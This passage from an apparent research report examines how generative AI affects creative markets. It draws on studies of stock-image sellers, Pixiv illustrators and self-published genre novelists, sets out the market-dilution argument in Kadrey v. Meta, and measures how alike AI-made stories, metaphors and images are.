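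In the example, $15 is well above the $2 cost of extra care, and the market can settle at a point where 93% of stories are careful although only about 4% of readers are choosy. Those four or so readers give each careful story about two extra views, worth $2, which exactly covers the extra care. The other readers also get mostly careful stories, without being choosy themselves.

Even so, a market that starts with too few careful stories and choosy readers can get stuck without either. If fewer than about 7% of stories are careful, looking for them isn't worth the effort. If fewer than about 4% of readers are also choosy, writing carefully isn't worth the effort either, so careful stories and choosy readers both disappear.

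Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that generative AI could push platforms towards collapse by making good work harder to find. Their model has a fixed number of creators, but its formula can show what would happen if that number rose sharply. Suppose readers still have time for ten stories a week, and choosing carefully means checking every story on the site at a cost of 10 cents each.

| Stories a week | Cost of being choosy | Most it can be worth |
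|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2 | $15 |
| 100 | $10 | $27 |
| 300 | $30 | $29 |

In the model, collapse comes at about 290 stories. A tool that saved readers from checking every story would delay it. Chujyo and colleagues haven't tested the model on data, and it treats all readers as alike. In reality, some people enjoy hunting for good books, which would help keep quality up.

### If AI work is better than most human work

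Evidence from 2026 suggests it is no longer safe to assume that cheap work is poor work, as it mostly has been so far. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market in computer games. The human designers, a mix of amateurs and creative-industry professionals, improved a basic game by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For the AI's games, another model wrote a single instruction to the same agent and could not test the result. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play the improved game for at least a minute instead of the basic one, and sometimes had to pay.

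Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. In a later round with new buyers, the AI's games also beat the professionals', though by less. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. The AI's games had an advantage across the whole range except the bottom tenth, so no group of outstanding human designers beat the AI's best games. One reason may be that the AI's instructions contained more ideas, since its single instruction averaged 235 words, while the professionals' three together came to 89.

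People played these tiny games for about a minute, and the human designers spent minutes on them. Conlon and Schwardmann expect the results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about books and music, where a few stars do far better than everyone else.

*AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) describes a study in which 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by AI. Readers often rated the AI stories higher, although they still valued human authorship more. They also weren't good at telling which was which, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). With only three stories of each kind, the results depend a lot on which ones the researchers chose.

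Expert and general readers also look for different things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, general readers mostly explained their preferences by flow and clarity, while trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the imagery. General readers could therefore come to prefer AI writing to most human work well before it satisfies critics.

If readers pay more for a work because a person made it, human creators can survive even when AI work is better. The evidence on this is mixed:

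- In the game experiment, telling buyers who had designed each game made no detectable difference to what they would pay.
- In *Know Your Author* (2026), short stories averaged 4.72 when labelled as human, 4.52 when labelled as AI and 4.37 with no label. These differences could easily be due to chance, but with about 250 readers the study could have missed a modest penalty for AI.
- Researchers at the University of Michigan did find a penalty. People judged identical creative writing as less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought that AI had helped to write it, according to University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026).

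Without such a premium, the gap above the ceiling can extend to the highest quality. In the example where readers pay $200 for each point of quality above the ceiling, human work is profitable only if its quality is at least 82. If the ceiling rises from 65 to just over 75, human work is unprofitable even at a quality of 100. This result depends on the example's costs and prices, but it shows how a modest improvement in AI could eliminate paid human work at every level of quality.

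Readers may still be better off. Krasowski adds a chatbot to his model that draws on everything creators publish and competes with them for readers. The chatbot lowers the average quality of what people consume if it is weak and raises it if it is strong. With the numbers used earlier, the turning point comes when fewer than 1% of people use the chatbot, because in the model those few people get answers hundreds of times better than what everyone else reads. That average is a poor guide to what a typical reader gets, so it is more believable that a turning point exists than that it falls below 1%.

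Better AI also makes collapse less harmful in the model of choosy readers. If a careless story, written entirely by AI, were worth only 30 cents less than a careful one instead of $3 less, being choosy would be worth at most $1.50, less than the $2 it costs. Readers would stop choosing and writers would stop taking care, but each reader would lose only 30 cents a story.

Designers in the game experiment wrongly expected buyers to value their games more than the AI's. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs predicted that buyers would pay nine cents more for their games, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that workers who don't expect AI to replace them have little reason to retrain in advance, so they are worse off when they lose their work.

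## When AI-made work displaces human work

People who sell stock images, draw fan art or write romance novels have been competing with AI since 2022, and economists have begun to count how many of them have continued. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest websites for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license for adverts and articles. It also sets out a theory of how such a market could change.

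### A map of possible outcomes

Goldberg and Lam draw a map with two axes: how much cheaper AI images are to make than human ones, and how much better or worse buyers find them on average.

In one model, making an image by hand costs some people more than others, and those with the highest costs are the best at using AI. While AI is expensive, nobody uses it. Once its cost falls far enough, people who could never have made a living from photography start selling AI images, while skilled photographers continue to sell their own. Each new seller takes some of the buyers' attention, so photographers who were barely breaking even stop. If AI becomes cheaper still, even the best photographer can't compete, and all new images come from AI. When AI images are better, each of these changes requires a smaller cost advantage.

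Human and AI sellers coexist over a wide range of costs partly because the model assumes that people are good at either photography or AI. If skilled photographers are also the best at using AI, they will switch to it much sooner.

Whether the market grows or shrinks depends mainly on quality. Each visitor in the model looks at one random image and licenses it if it suits her. People decide whether to visit by a simple rule:

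share of people who visit = average chance that an image suits + a bonus for the number of sellers

Suppose 10,000 people might use a site with 100 human sellers, whose images suit a visitor 30% of the time. The bonus adds ten percentage points for every 100 sellers, so 40% of people visit, and they license 1,200 images. Then 100 AI sellers join.

| Chance that an AI image suits a visitor | Visitors | Images sold | Sold by human sellers |
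|---|---|---|---|
| No AI sellers | 4,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 6% | 3,800 | 684 | 570 |
| 24% | 4,700 | 1,269 | 705 |
| 30% | 5,000 | 1,500 | 750 |
| 60% | 6,500 | 2,925 | 975 |

At 6%, the AI images are so poor that some visitors stay away and sales fall by 43%. This is the region of the map where poor entrants congest the market and buyers leave, much as in Akerlof's market for used cars. At 24%, AI images are still worse than human ones, but the wider choice attracts enough visitors for sales to grow. From 30% upwards, buyers get more choice without loss of quality.

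Human sellers lose sales in every row, because half of all visitors now look at an AI image. Even at 60%, where the average seller does better than before, a human seller's sales fall from 12 images to fewer than 10. The example keeps the number of sellers fixed, but in the model some human sellers would leave.

### Stock images

In December 2022, the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. It did not allow AI images of branded subjects such as Starbucks or Chanel because of copyright worries. Goldberg and Lam compared about 1,450 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 branded ones. Anything that affected the whole site should show up in both groups, so they attribute the difference between the two to AI. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

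Prices couldn't adjust, because the site charges the same for every image. If a buyer pays $30 a month for ten images, the artist gets about $1 for each one.

The estimates have changed since the 2025 paper. The abstract of a talk, Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer ones.

| Change in ordinary subjects relative to branded ones | 2025 paper | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
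| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Human sellers | −23% | −29% |
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New human images | −20% | −15% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Human images sold | −32% | −28% |

(The 2025 paper puts the growth in sales at 39%, but that is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to 48%.)

The loss to human sellers is better established than the growth of the market. Goldberg and Lam could see whether each image had sold by the time they collected the data, but not when, and 73% had never sold. The market grew by only 13% when they spread sales over the months after publication, and by 26% when they matched each ordinary subject with a similar-sized branded one. Human sales fell by at least a third in both checks.

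Goldberg and Lam also report that the variety of new images rose by 28% to 35% and their quality by about 2%. They measured quality by a model's prediction of whether an image would sell, and variety by how much images within a subject differed from one another, which is closer to what this report calls diversity. Their tables imply smaller gains of about 6% in variety and 1% in quality. The 2026 abstract reports a 10% gain in quality, but also that AI images are heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture.

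Much of the decline in human sellers came before many AI images had arrived. In the six months after the announcement, the number of human sellers in ordinary subjects fell by 16% relative to branded ones. Goldberg and Lam found contributors on a sellers' forum asking how they could compete with someone who generates a hundred images effortlessly. Some artists may have left because they expected to lose sales, or because they objected to the policy.

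Other human sellers may have moved to branded subjects, where AI couldn't compete. Because those subjects are the comparison group, such moves would make the fall look larger than it was. Goldberg and Lam repeated the comparison, giving more weight to the branded subjects that least resembled each ordinary one, since sellers are less likely to move between dissimilar subjects. The number of human sellers still fell by about 17%.

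The paper's tables don't support its claim that niche subjects tipped almost completely to AI. In subjects with fewer images than the median, 18% of human sellers left, compared with 25% in larger subjects. Total output grew by 163% in the smaller subjects and 85% in the larger ones, so AI images were a larger addition in the smaller subjects. Across all ordinary subjects, people still made 64% of new images after the change. According to the 2026 abstract, human sellers responded to AI by moving into niches, which fits the tables better.

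In Goldberg and Lam's framework, this market grew while each image became less likely to sell. Buyers stayed, perhaps partly because staff check every submission and reject poor or repetitive images. A contributor on the forum said this checking took many more moderators and estimated that 85% to 90% of the million new items a week were AI-made.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese website where people post anime- and manga-style art. The NovelAI image generator, launched on 3 October 2022, drew in that style for as little as $10 a month. By November, AI had made about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. A comic needs the same character to look the same in every panel, which the software of the time couldn't manage. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used this difference to measure AI's effect by comparing about 675,000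 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch.

Fewer than 0.5% of these people went on to post mainly AI-generated work, and newcomers posted nearly all the AI images. An illustrator who joined to post AI images uploaded about 15 a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator.

Established illustrators uploaded 10.1% less after the launch, relative to comic artists. The effect varied a good deal:

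| Group of illustrators | Change in uploads |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Those who mostly linked to sites where they sell work | −14.3% |
| The rest | −9.4% |
| The 1% who had posted most | about −15% |
| The less active half | about +7% |

The gap between commercial and other illustrators is less certain than it looks in the table. It is only marginally significant, and part of it is there because commercial comic artists, the comparison group, uploaded more after the launch.

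Illustrators also lost attention. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they like, and Kim and colleagues, who could see when each bookmark was made, found that bookmarks per human illustration fell by 29% to 32% relative to comics. This matters for income because illustrators use free posts to attract people who may then pay for a subscription or commission a picture.

If AI images caused these losses, the losses should be larger where AI images were more common. Most art on Pixiv is about a particular franchise, such as Pokémon or the video game Genshin Impact. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues divided the number of AI illustrations posted per month after the launch by the number of all illustrations posted per month before it. By their estimates, a franchise where this ratio was 0.5 lost about 45% more of its bookmarks per post than one with no AI images. Its illustrators uploaded about 7%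 less, though this difference could be due to chance. At least in the short run, AI images on Pixiv diluted attention much more than they crowded out human work.

Illustrators also changed what they drew. Posts carry tags, such as "black hair", that help people find them. Among the 15% of illustrators whose usual tags had attracted the most AI images, the tags most heavily used by AI fell from about 20% of all the tags they used to 18%. Illustrators whose franchises had received the most AI images began drawing for more franchises, perhaps to reduce the chance that AI images would flood all of them.

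The data end in March 2023, six months after the launch. Image generators have since become far better, and six months is a short time for artists to give up their careers. Comic artists are also an imperfect comparison group, because for about a fifth of them, more than 40% of posts were illustrations. If AI discouraged comic artists too, the true effect on illustrators was larger than 10%.

### Genre novels

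Bookmarks are only a rough guide to income. One of the five biggest publishers gave Chakrabarty and colleagues daily sales and prices for 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance, thrillers and fantasy, all released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran an AI detector on the full text of each novel and added up its revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale.

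| Share of the text that the detector flagged | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

AI-heavy novels (the bottom row) made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, and only 10% of the best-selling twentieth. But these figures are averages over more than three years, during which AI-heavy novels went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of the sample's sales in the second quarter of 2026. By then, they were also 31% of the sampled books newly entering the top 25 for their genre. The best-selling one sold 80,431 copies in a year and took in $643,000 before Amazon's share. Human-written novels are therefore competing with some AI-heavy novels that sell well.

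Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of books in the catalogue grew 38-fold, the number selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19-fold, and quarterly revenue grew ninefold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half.

Much of that comes from the sample's design, which includes only books published since January 2023. If authors had released the same number every quarter, the catalogue would still have grown 13-fold by the 13th quarter. Revenue per book would probably have fallen too, because older books usually sell more slowly and the sample went from all new books in early 2023 to mostly old ones by 2026.

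Comparing books at the same age avoids this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days for novels published in 2023 and in 2025, counting only those that sold at least one copy. Among novels with no detected AI text, revenue per title fell in seven of eight genres and rose by 35% in the eighth, which combined fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI arrived last and was least common in that group, which suggests that AI caused the falls elsewhere.

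The researchers point out that low-earning AI books can't explain a fall among human books by dragging down the average. That is right, but the mixture of human books can also change. If some popular authors began using AI, their new books left the human group. If more beginners published their first novels, the average could have fallen without any author earning less. Launch revenue per book also rose in every group in 2024, when AI books were already multiplying, and fell below its 2023 level only afterwards. Fantasy, the one genre that did well, may have been in fashion. Following the same authors over time would settle much of this.

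Human novels held about 88% of top-25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI-heavy titles, and 63% in those with the most. Some of that difference is inevitable, since AI-heavy novels can't take many of those places where there are hardly any such novels. But it also shows that some of them do reach the top 25.

### Dilution in court

These figures matter in American copyright law, which allows "fair" uses of a work without permission. Courts weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 well-known authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries, and Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025.

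The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), describes three kinds of harm that the judge considered. He rejected the first because Llama did not reproduce any meaningful amount of the plaintiffs' books, and the second because the plaintiffs had no right to the fees they might have charged for training. The third was *market dilution*, in which a model trained on books helps people produce so many competing works that the originals sell less, even though none of the new works is a copy. The judge thought dilution highly relevant, but the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of it. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, identifies dilution as a new challenge for AI companies that rely on fair use.

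The judge also suggested that dilution would make training on copyrighted books illegal in most cases. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) points out that this remark was not part of the decision itself, so it doesn't bind other courts.

Lawyers and judges disagree about the dilution argument. Two days before Judge Chhabria's ruling in the Meta case, Judge William Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which nobody would call an offence against authors, according to the Mass Law Blog's account of *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce far more competing work than any schoolchild could. Meta objected that dilution had never made a difference in a case. Chhabria replied that courts have to consider big changes in technology when they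 decide fair use, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reports. The Copyright Office had already endorsed the dilution argument in a report.

Chakrabarty and colleagues present their study as the kind of evidence the case lacked, and it does show AI-heavy and human novels competing in one market. But the authors who sued were famous, while the novels in the study are self-published genre fiction, and the judge expected the harm to vary with the kind of work. A court would also have to connect the harm to the copying. As Chakrabarty and colleagues note, competition without copying is not infringement, so a novelist whose books were never used for training has no claim, even if she loses many readers. Authors whose books were used might also have to show that a model trained without them would have caused less harm.

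### Why established authors can publish more and still lose

Illustrators and stock image sellers produced less, but Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI has not displaced authors who were publishing before AI. These findings can all be true because the studies measured different things.

| Work | Output of established or human creators | Return on each human work |
|---|---|---|
| Stock images (Goldberg) | 15% fewer images | 5% lower rate of sale |
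| Pixiv illustrations (Kim and colleagues) | 10% fewer uploads | 29% to 32% fewer bookmarks |
| Self-published genre novels (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Not measured for human authors | Lower launch revenue in seven of eight genres |
| Amazon e-books (Reimers and Waldfogel) | Higher from 2024 | Ratings roughly steady |

Creative workers can produce more without earning more. Suppose a novelist used to publish two books a year that earned $3,000 each. If each book now earns $2,000 and she publishes three, she still makes $6,000 but does more work for it. Makridis raises a similar possibility in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, that creative workers' hours may rise before their pay adjusts.

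AI can help authors write more books, though it doesn't always. Some established authors have used it, whereas hardly any established illustrators on Pixiv did. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 authors after their first AI-heavy novel and found that only 311 published more per month than before. Most of the increase came from authors who kept releasing AI-heavy books.

Ratings, which Reimers and Waldfogel projected several years ahead, roughly measure how many people read a book, while revenue also depends on price. If a large supply of cheap AI novels forces human authors to charge less, their revenue falls even if just as many people read their books. A book can also lose sales at launch and make them up later, and that loss would appear in the 90-day figures but not in the long-run ones.

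The two studies also cover different books. The established authors in Reimers and Waldfogel's study include writers on economics, history and sport, while Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at genre fiction. Many romance and thriller readers want something similar to the last book they enjoyed, so one author can easily replace another. A reader who wants a particular biography has fewer alternatives.

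Subscriptions probably make it easier for AI-made work to displace human work. About half of the e-books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, where readers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author and authors are paid from a shared pool. In genres where more novels belong to the service, the sales lead of human novels over AI-heavy ones was 8.5 percentage points smaller, after adjustment for how common AI was. This comparison can't show that the subscription caused the difference, because the sales data don't separate borrowed books from purchases and genres differ in many other ways.

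Finally, a novel takes much longer to make than an illustration. An illustrator who gets few bookmarks this week can stop next week, but a novelist whose 2025 book earned little may already have written most of the next one. Her output could keep rising for a year or two after her income begins to fall. The e-book data end in December 2025, so they may end too early to show a decline in output.

### What makes people stop, and what lets them carry on

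In *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that people and AI can reach a stable balance. In their model, creators get attention in proportion to how much content they make, adjusted for quality, and AI learns from human work.

Suppose the attention on one topic is worth $10,000 a week, ten people compete for it, and each unit of content costs $1 of effort to make. They settle at 9,000 units in total, and each person earns $1,000 and spends $900. Now suppose AI adds three units for every one that people make. People then get only a quarter of the attention, worth $2,500, so they cut their total output to 2,250 units, and each earns $250 and spends $225. All ten still make content, but they make three-quarters less of it. AI can therefore displace much of the human work in a market even when human and AI creators coexist.

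The balance lasts because AI's output falls when people make less. If AI supplied 10,000 units a week however much people made, even the first human unit would earn less than the dollar it cost to make, so people would stop producing. This protection is weak in the short run, since existing models could keep making Pokémon pictures even if every human illustrator quit tomorrow. It may matter more when tastes change and models have no recent human work to train on.

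People who enjoy the work carry on for reasons other than money. The less active half of Pixiv's illustrators posted more after the launch, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches. The heaviest posters cut back the most, and sellers of stock images, who are paid by the piece, left in large numbers. AI is therefore likely to crowd out prolific, paid creators the most and hobbyists the least. A platform could keep most of its creators and still lose much of its human-made work.

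AI work also displaces more human work when the two are close substitutes. A buyer who needs a picture of a tennis ball can use almost any good one, so AI images take sales directly from human ones. Comics were safer than illustrations in 2022 because AI couldn't keep a character consistent. Such technical barriers tend to fall. AI can now track characters and plots through a 100,000-word story, and newer image generators can redraw the same character in different scenes.

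Legal barriers could last longer, but the evidence that they help is thin. The stock image site requires a signed release from any person whose likeness appears in an image, which AI users may find hard to provide. About 20% of human sellers left in subjects that mostly show people, compared with 24% in other subjects. But the number of images also grew faster in the subjects showing people, so the rule didn't keep AI out. Goldberg and Lam also think labels helped human and AI images coexist, but the site required labels everywhere, so there was no unlabelled market for comparison.

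A growing market doesn't by itself protect human creators. On the stock image site, total sales rose while sales of human-made images fell by more than a quarter. Human creators gain from AI's arrival only if AI work attracts buyers who also want human work, or if buyers look for a particular person's work. An unknown author has to compete with every new AI title in the genre, while an author with loyal readers has an advantage over those titles.

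The other defence is to move to different subjects, which both illustrators and stock image sellers tried. This works best when a subject is too small or unfamiliar for AI users to have noticed. But once a new kind of picture sells well, anyone can ask a model for something similar, so a human artist may have only a short time to earn enough from it to justify the work of finding it.

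## Whether more products means more diversity

An illustrator who takes up a new subject to get away from AI images widens the range of pictures people can see. Whether the whole market becomes more diverse also depends on how people spread their choices across works and how similar those works are.

### Counting products by what people choose

A plain count of titles gives a novel with no readers the same weight as a bestseller. The *effective number* of products takes account of each title's share of sales, *s*:

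effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

If 100 novels each have 1% of sales, the squares of their shares add up to 0.01, and the effective number of novels, which is 1 divided by that sum, is 100. If 900 more novels come out, ten novels might end up with 5% of sales each while the other 990 split the remaining half evenly. The squares of the ten largest shares then add up to 0.025 and the rest add almost nothing, so the effective number is about 40. There are ten times as many novels, but sales are as concentrated as they would be with 40 equally popular ones.

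The sum inside the brackets is the chance that two sales picked at random are of the same title. In the example, it rises from 1% to 2.5%.

The count and the effective number can differ a lot in practice. AI books made up more than half of the new e-books for 2025 in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample but got only about 12% of the ratings. If the human books would have had the same shares relative to one another without the AI books, the AI books raised the effective number by at most 29%, and by less if a few of them got most of the 12%.

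### Measuring how alike works are

The effective number treats any two titles as completely different. To measure how alike two texts are, researchers usually run them through an *embedding* model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common.

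Suppose the list had only two numbers, one for romance and one for murder. If one novel had 4 for romance and 3 for murder, and another had 3 for romance and 4 for murder, their similarity would be (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A pure romance and a pure murder story would have a similarity of 0. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning.

Similarity fits easily into the effective number. Instead of the chance that two random purchases are the same title, we can use the average similarity between them:

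effective number, allowing for similarity = 1 / average similarity of two random purchases

Suppose one shop sells forty brands of strawberry jam, another sells jams made from ten different fruits, and every jam in a shop sells equally well. If any two strawberry jams have a similarity of 0.9 and any two jams from different fruits have a similarity of 0.2, the first shop offers the equivalent of 1.1 completely distinct products and the second offers 3.6.

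These figures depend heavily on the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that AI answers to unrelated requests typically have a similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Two quite different metaphors can therefore reach 0.8, a figure that sounds like near-duplication. Embeddings are more useful for comparing groups of works measured in the same way than for judging how alike any two works are.

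### Why AI-made works resemble one another

A language model writes by choosing likely words, and the most likely idea is usually a common one. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18%, a pickpocket in 16% and a weaver in 14% (some answers offered several metaphors). The answers contained 37 different metaphors, but by the squared-shares formula they were only as varied as about 3.6 equally common ones.

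Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text and towards similar goals, which could make them resemble one another. In one standard test of creativity, people or models name ten words that are as different from each other as possible. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, cite a study in which more than 90% of the models' answers to this test included the word "ocean". The training that makes a model helpful may narrow its output further. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on the diversity of AI output, cites a study in which people wrote less diverse essays with a model that had this training than with one that did not.

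A model's tendency to give similar answers to the same request matters more for a market than for a single author. If a thousand novelists each think of the most obvious plot for a ghost story, their plots will differ somewhat because their lives have given them different ideas of what is obvious, but if they all ask the same model, they may get nearly the same plot.

### Better stories that are more alike

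The best-known early evidence is an experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI help, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

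| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (such as how publishable the story seemed) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The ratings are averages, so AI ideas didn't improve every story. People who had scored low on the ten-word test gained the most, and AI ideas made little difference to the highest scorers.

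The rise in similarity is smaller than the study's title suggests, at about a tenth of the gap between the most and least typical stories in the group that wrote without AI. Doshi and Hauser describe the result as a social dilemma because each writer does better by using AI, but the stories as a whole are less varied. People wrote every story in the experiment themselves, so the results provide little evidence about stories written entirely by AI.

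Later studies compared AI's own ideas with human ones and found larger gaps. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human and AI ideas from four studies, including business ideas and unusual uses for objects. The AI ideas were less diverse in all four, with gaps from small to very large. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which human essays added about two to eight times as much to the diversity of a collection as GPT-4 essays did. The most extreme result came from a toy design task described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), where only 6% of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unlike all the others, compared with 100% of the ideas people produced alone. Most of these studies used models that are now several generations old.

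### What holds up with newer models

In a 2025 paper on newer models, Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind". They asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues could not reproduce this. Among answers from 43 other models, which Jiang and colleagues supplied, 90% used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many other images. Time was also among the least diverse of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so the example favored the claim.

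The wider finding still holds, but in a weaker form. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also exceed 0.8, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. But 61% is still two to three times what this would explain.

It is also unclear how people would have answered. The metaphor of time as a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and many people would probably choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers, but suspected that most of the submissions were AI-generated and discarded them.

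Patel and colleagues measured how the similarity between models' answers has changed over time. They gave the same requests to 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared answers from different companies' models of about the same age. When the models were asked for unusual uses for things like a shoe or a hammer, the average distance between answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 requests taken from real conversations, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

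Patel and colleagues infer that models are becoming less creative, but this doesn't follow, because answers can become more alike and also better. Their comparison also uses only one answer from each model to each request. It treats each list of uses as one text, so lists that have become more alike in length or layout could look more alike in content.

Rewording the prompt helps to some extent. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more diverse by most measures. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 34%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, more answers were too odd to classify, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were good. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that careful prompts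 made individual ideas more novel, while ideas from different companies' models remained similar.

### More range, lower average

Artists who use image generators choose their own subjects, unlike people given a set task in an experiment. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than four million works by over 50,000 people on an art-sharing site. Artists who adopted AI doubled their output in the first month and settled at about 25% above their old level, according to *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*, a summary by the Digital Business Institute at the authors' university. The novelty of their most unusual subjects rose over time, but the average novelty of their subjects fell. Higher output can produce this pattern, because a larger number of draws from a bell curve can include more extreme values even if the curve's average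 is lower.

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed this up by studying 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023, comparing those who used AI with similar artists who didn't. They call the most unusual works the frontier. If each artwork were a pin on a board, placed according to its subject, the frontier would be the pins touching a rubber band stretched around them all.

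After the open-source image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022, AI users added more to the frontier than non-users. Averaged over the period since the first popular generator, they had about 2.2% more frontier works, but they would have had 2.1% fewer if they had made only as many pictures as non-users. AI widened the range by letting people make more pictures, though each picture was slightly less likely to be unusual.

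The gains also spread to more people. Before AI, the most prolific tenth of the artists who later used it made nearly 35% of that group's frontier works. Their share grew at first but fell to about 23% by the end of 2023, while the top tenth's share among artists who didn't use AI stayed above 30%. This is some of the best evidence that making creation easier lets people contribute who previously couldn't, perhaps because they lacked drawing skill or time.

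Zhou and colleagues' measure of diversity shows how widely the pictures vary but not how many are alike, so a site could gain a few strange pictures and a million similar portraits and still count as more diverse. AI images on the stock image site did cluster in a few kinds of picture. The measure also compares subjects rather than visual style, so it would not detect pictures of different subjects coming to look alike. Most of the artists were hobbyists, and an unusual subject is not necessarily one that anybody wants.

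### How much sameness matters

AI works can be very alike without reducing diversity much, as long as few people choose them. Suppose any two human novels have a similarity of 0.2, any two AI novels have a similarity of 0.8, and there are so many titles that two random purchases are almost never the same one. The table gives the effective number, adjusted for similarity, when the similarity between an AI novel and a human novel is 0.2 (the same as between two human novels) and when it is 0.1.

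| AI share of purchases | AI and human novels have similarity 0.2 | AI and human novels have similarity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 12% | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 25% | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At a 12% share, AI novels barely change diversity in the middle column and raise it slightly in the right-hand column. At 50%, diversity falls sharply in both. Diversity here therefore depends more on what people buy than on what producers upload, and people's reading can stay almost as diverse as before even when most of the catalogue is AI-made.

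Works for small audiences are a reason to expect more diversity. Suppose a million readers divide equally among ten novels, and then each of 100 groups of 1,000 readers switches to a novel written for its own interest, such as a mystery set in a beekeeping club. The number of titles rises from ten to 110, and the effective number from ten to about 12. The effective number understates the benefit because it doesn't measure how much better the new novels suit the tenth of readers who switched.

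### When platforms choose the same model

Many people will encounter AI-made work through an app or website that licenses a model from someone else. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study which models such platforms choose. One of their examples can be applied to two story apps. Half of all readers want romance and half want mysteries, and each model has a score out of 100 for how well it satisfies each group.

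| | Romance readers | Mystery readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 35 |
| Model B | 85 | 80 |
| Model C | 91 | 77 |

Readers go to the app that suits them better, or split evenly if the apps are the same. An app earns its share of readers times their satisfaction. When only models A and B exist, one app licenses A and the other licenses B. The app with A earns 0.5 × 90 = 45 from romance readers, and the app with B earns 0.5 × 80 = 40 from mystery readers. Neither gains by copying the other, and the average reader's satisfaction is 85.

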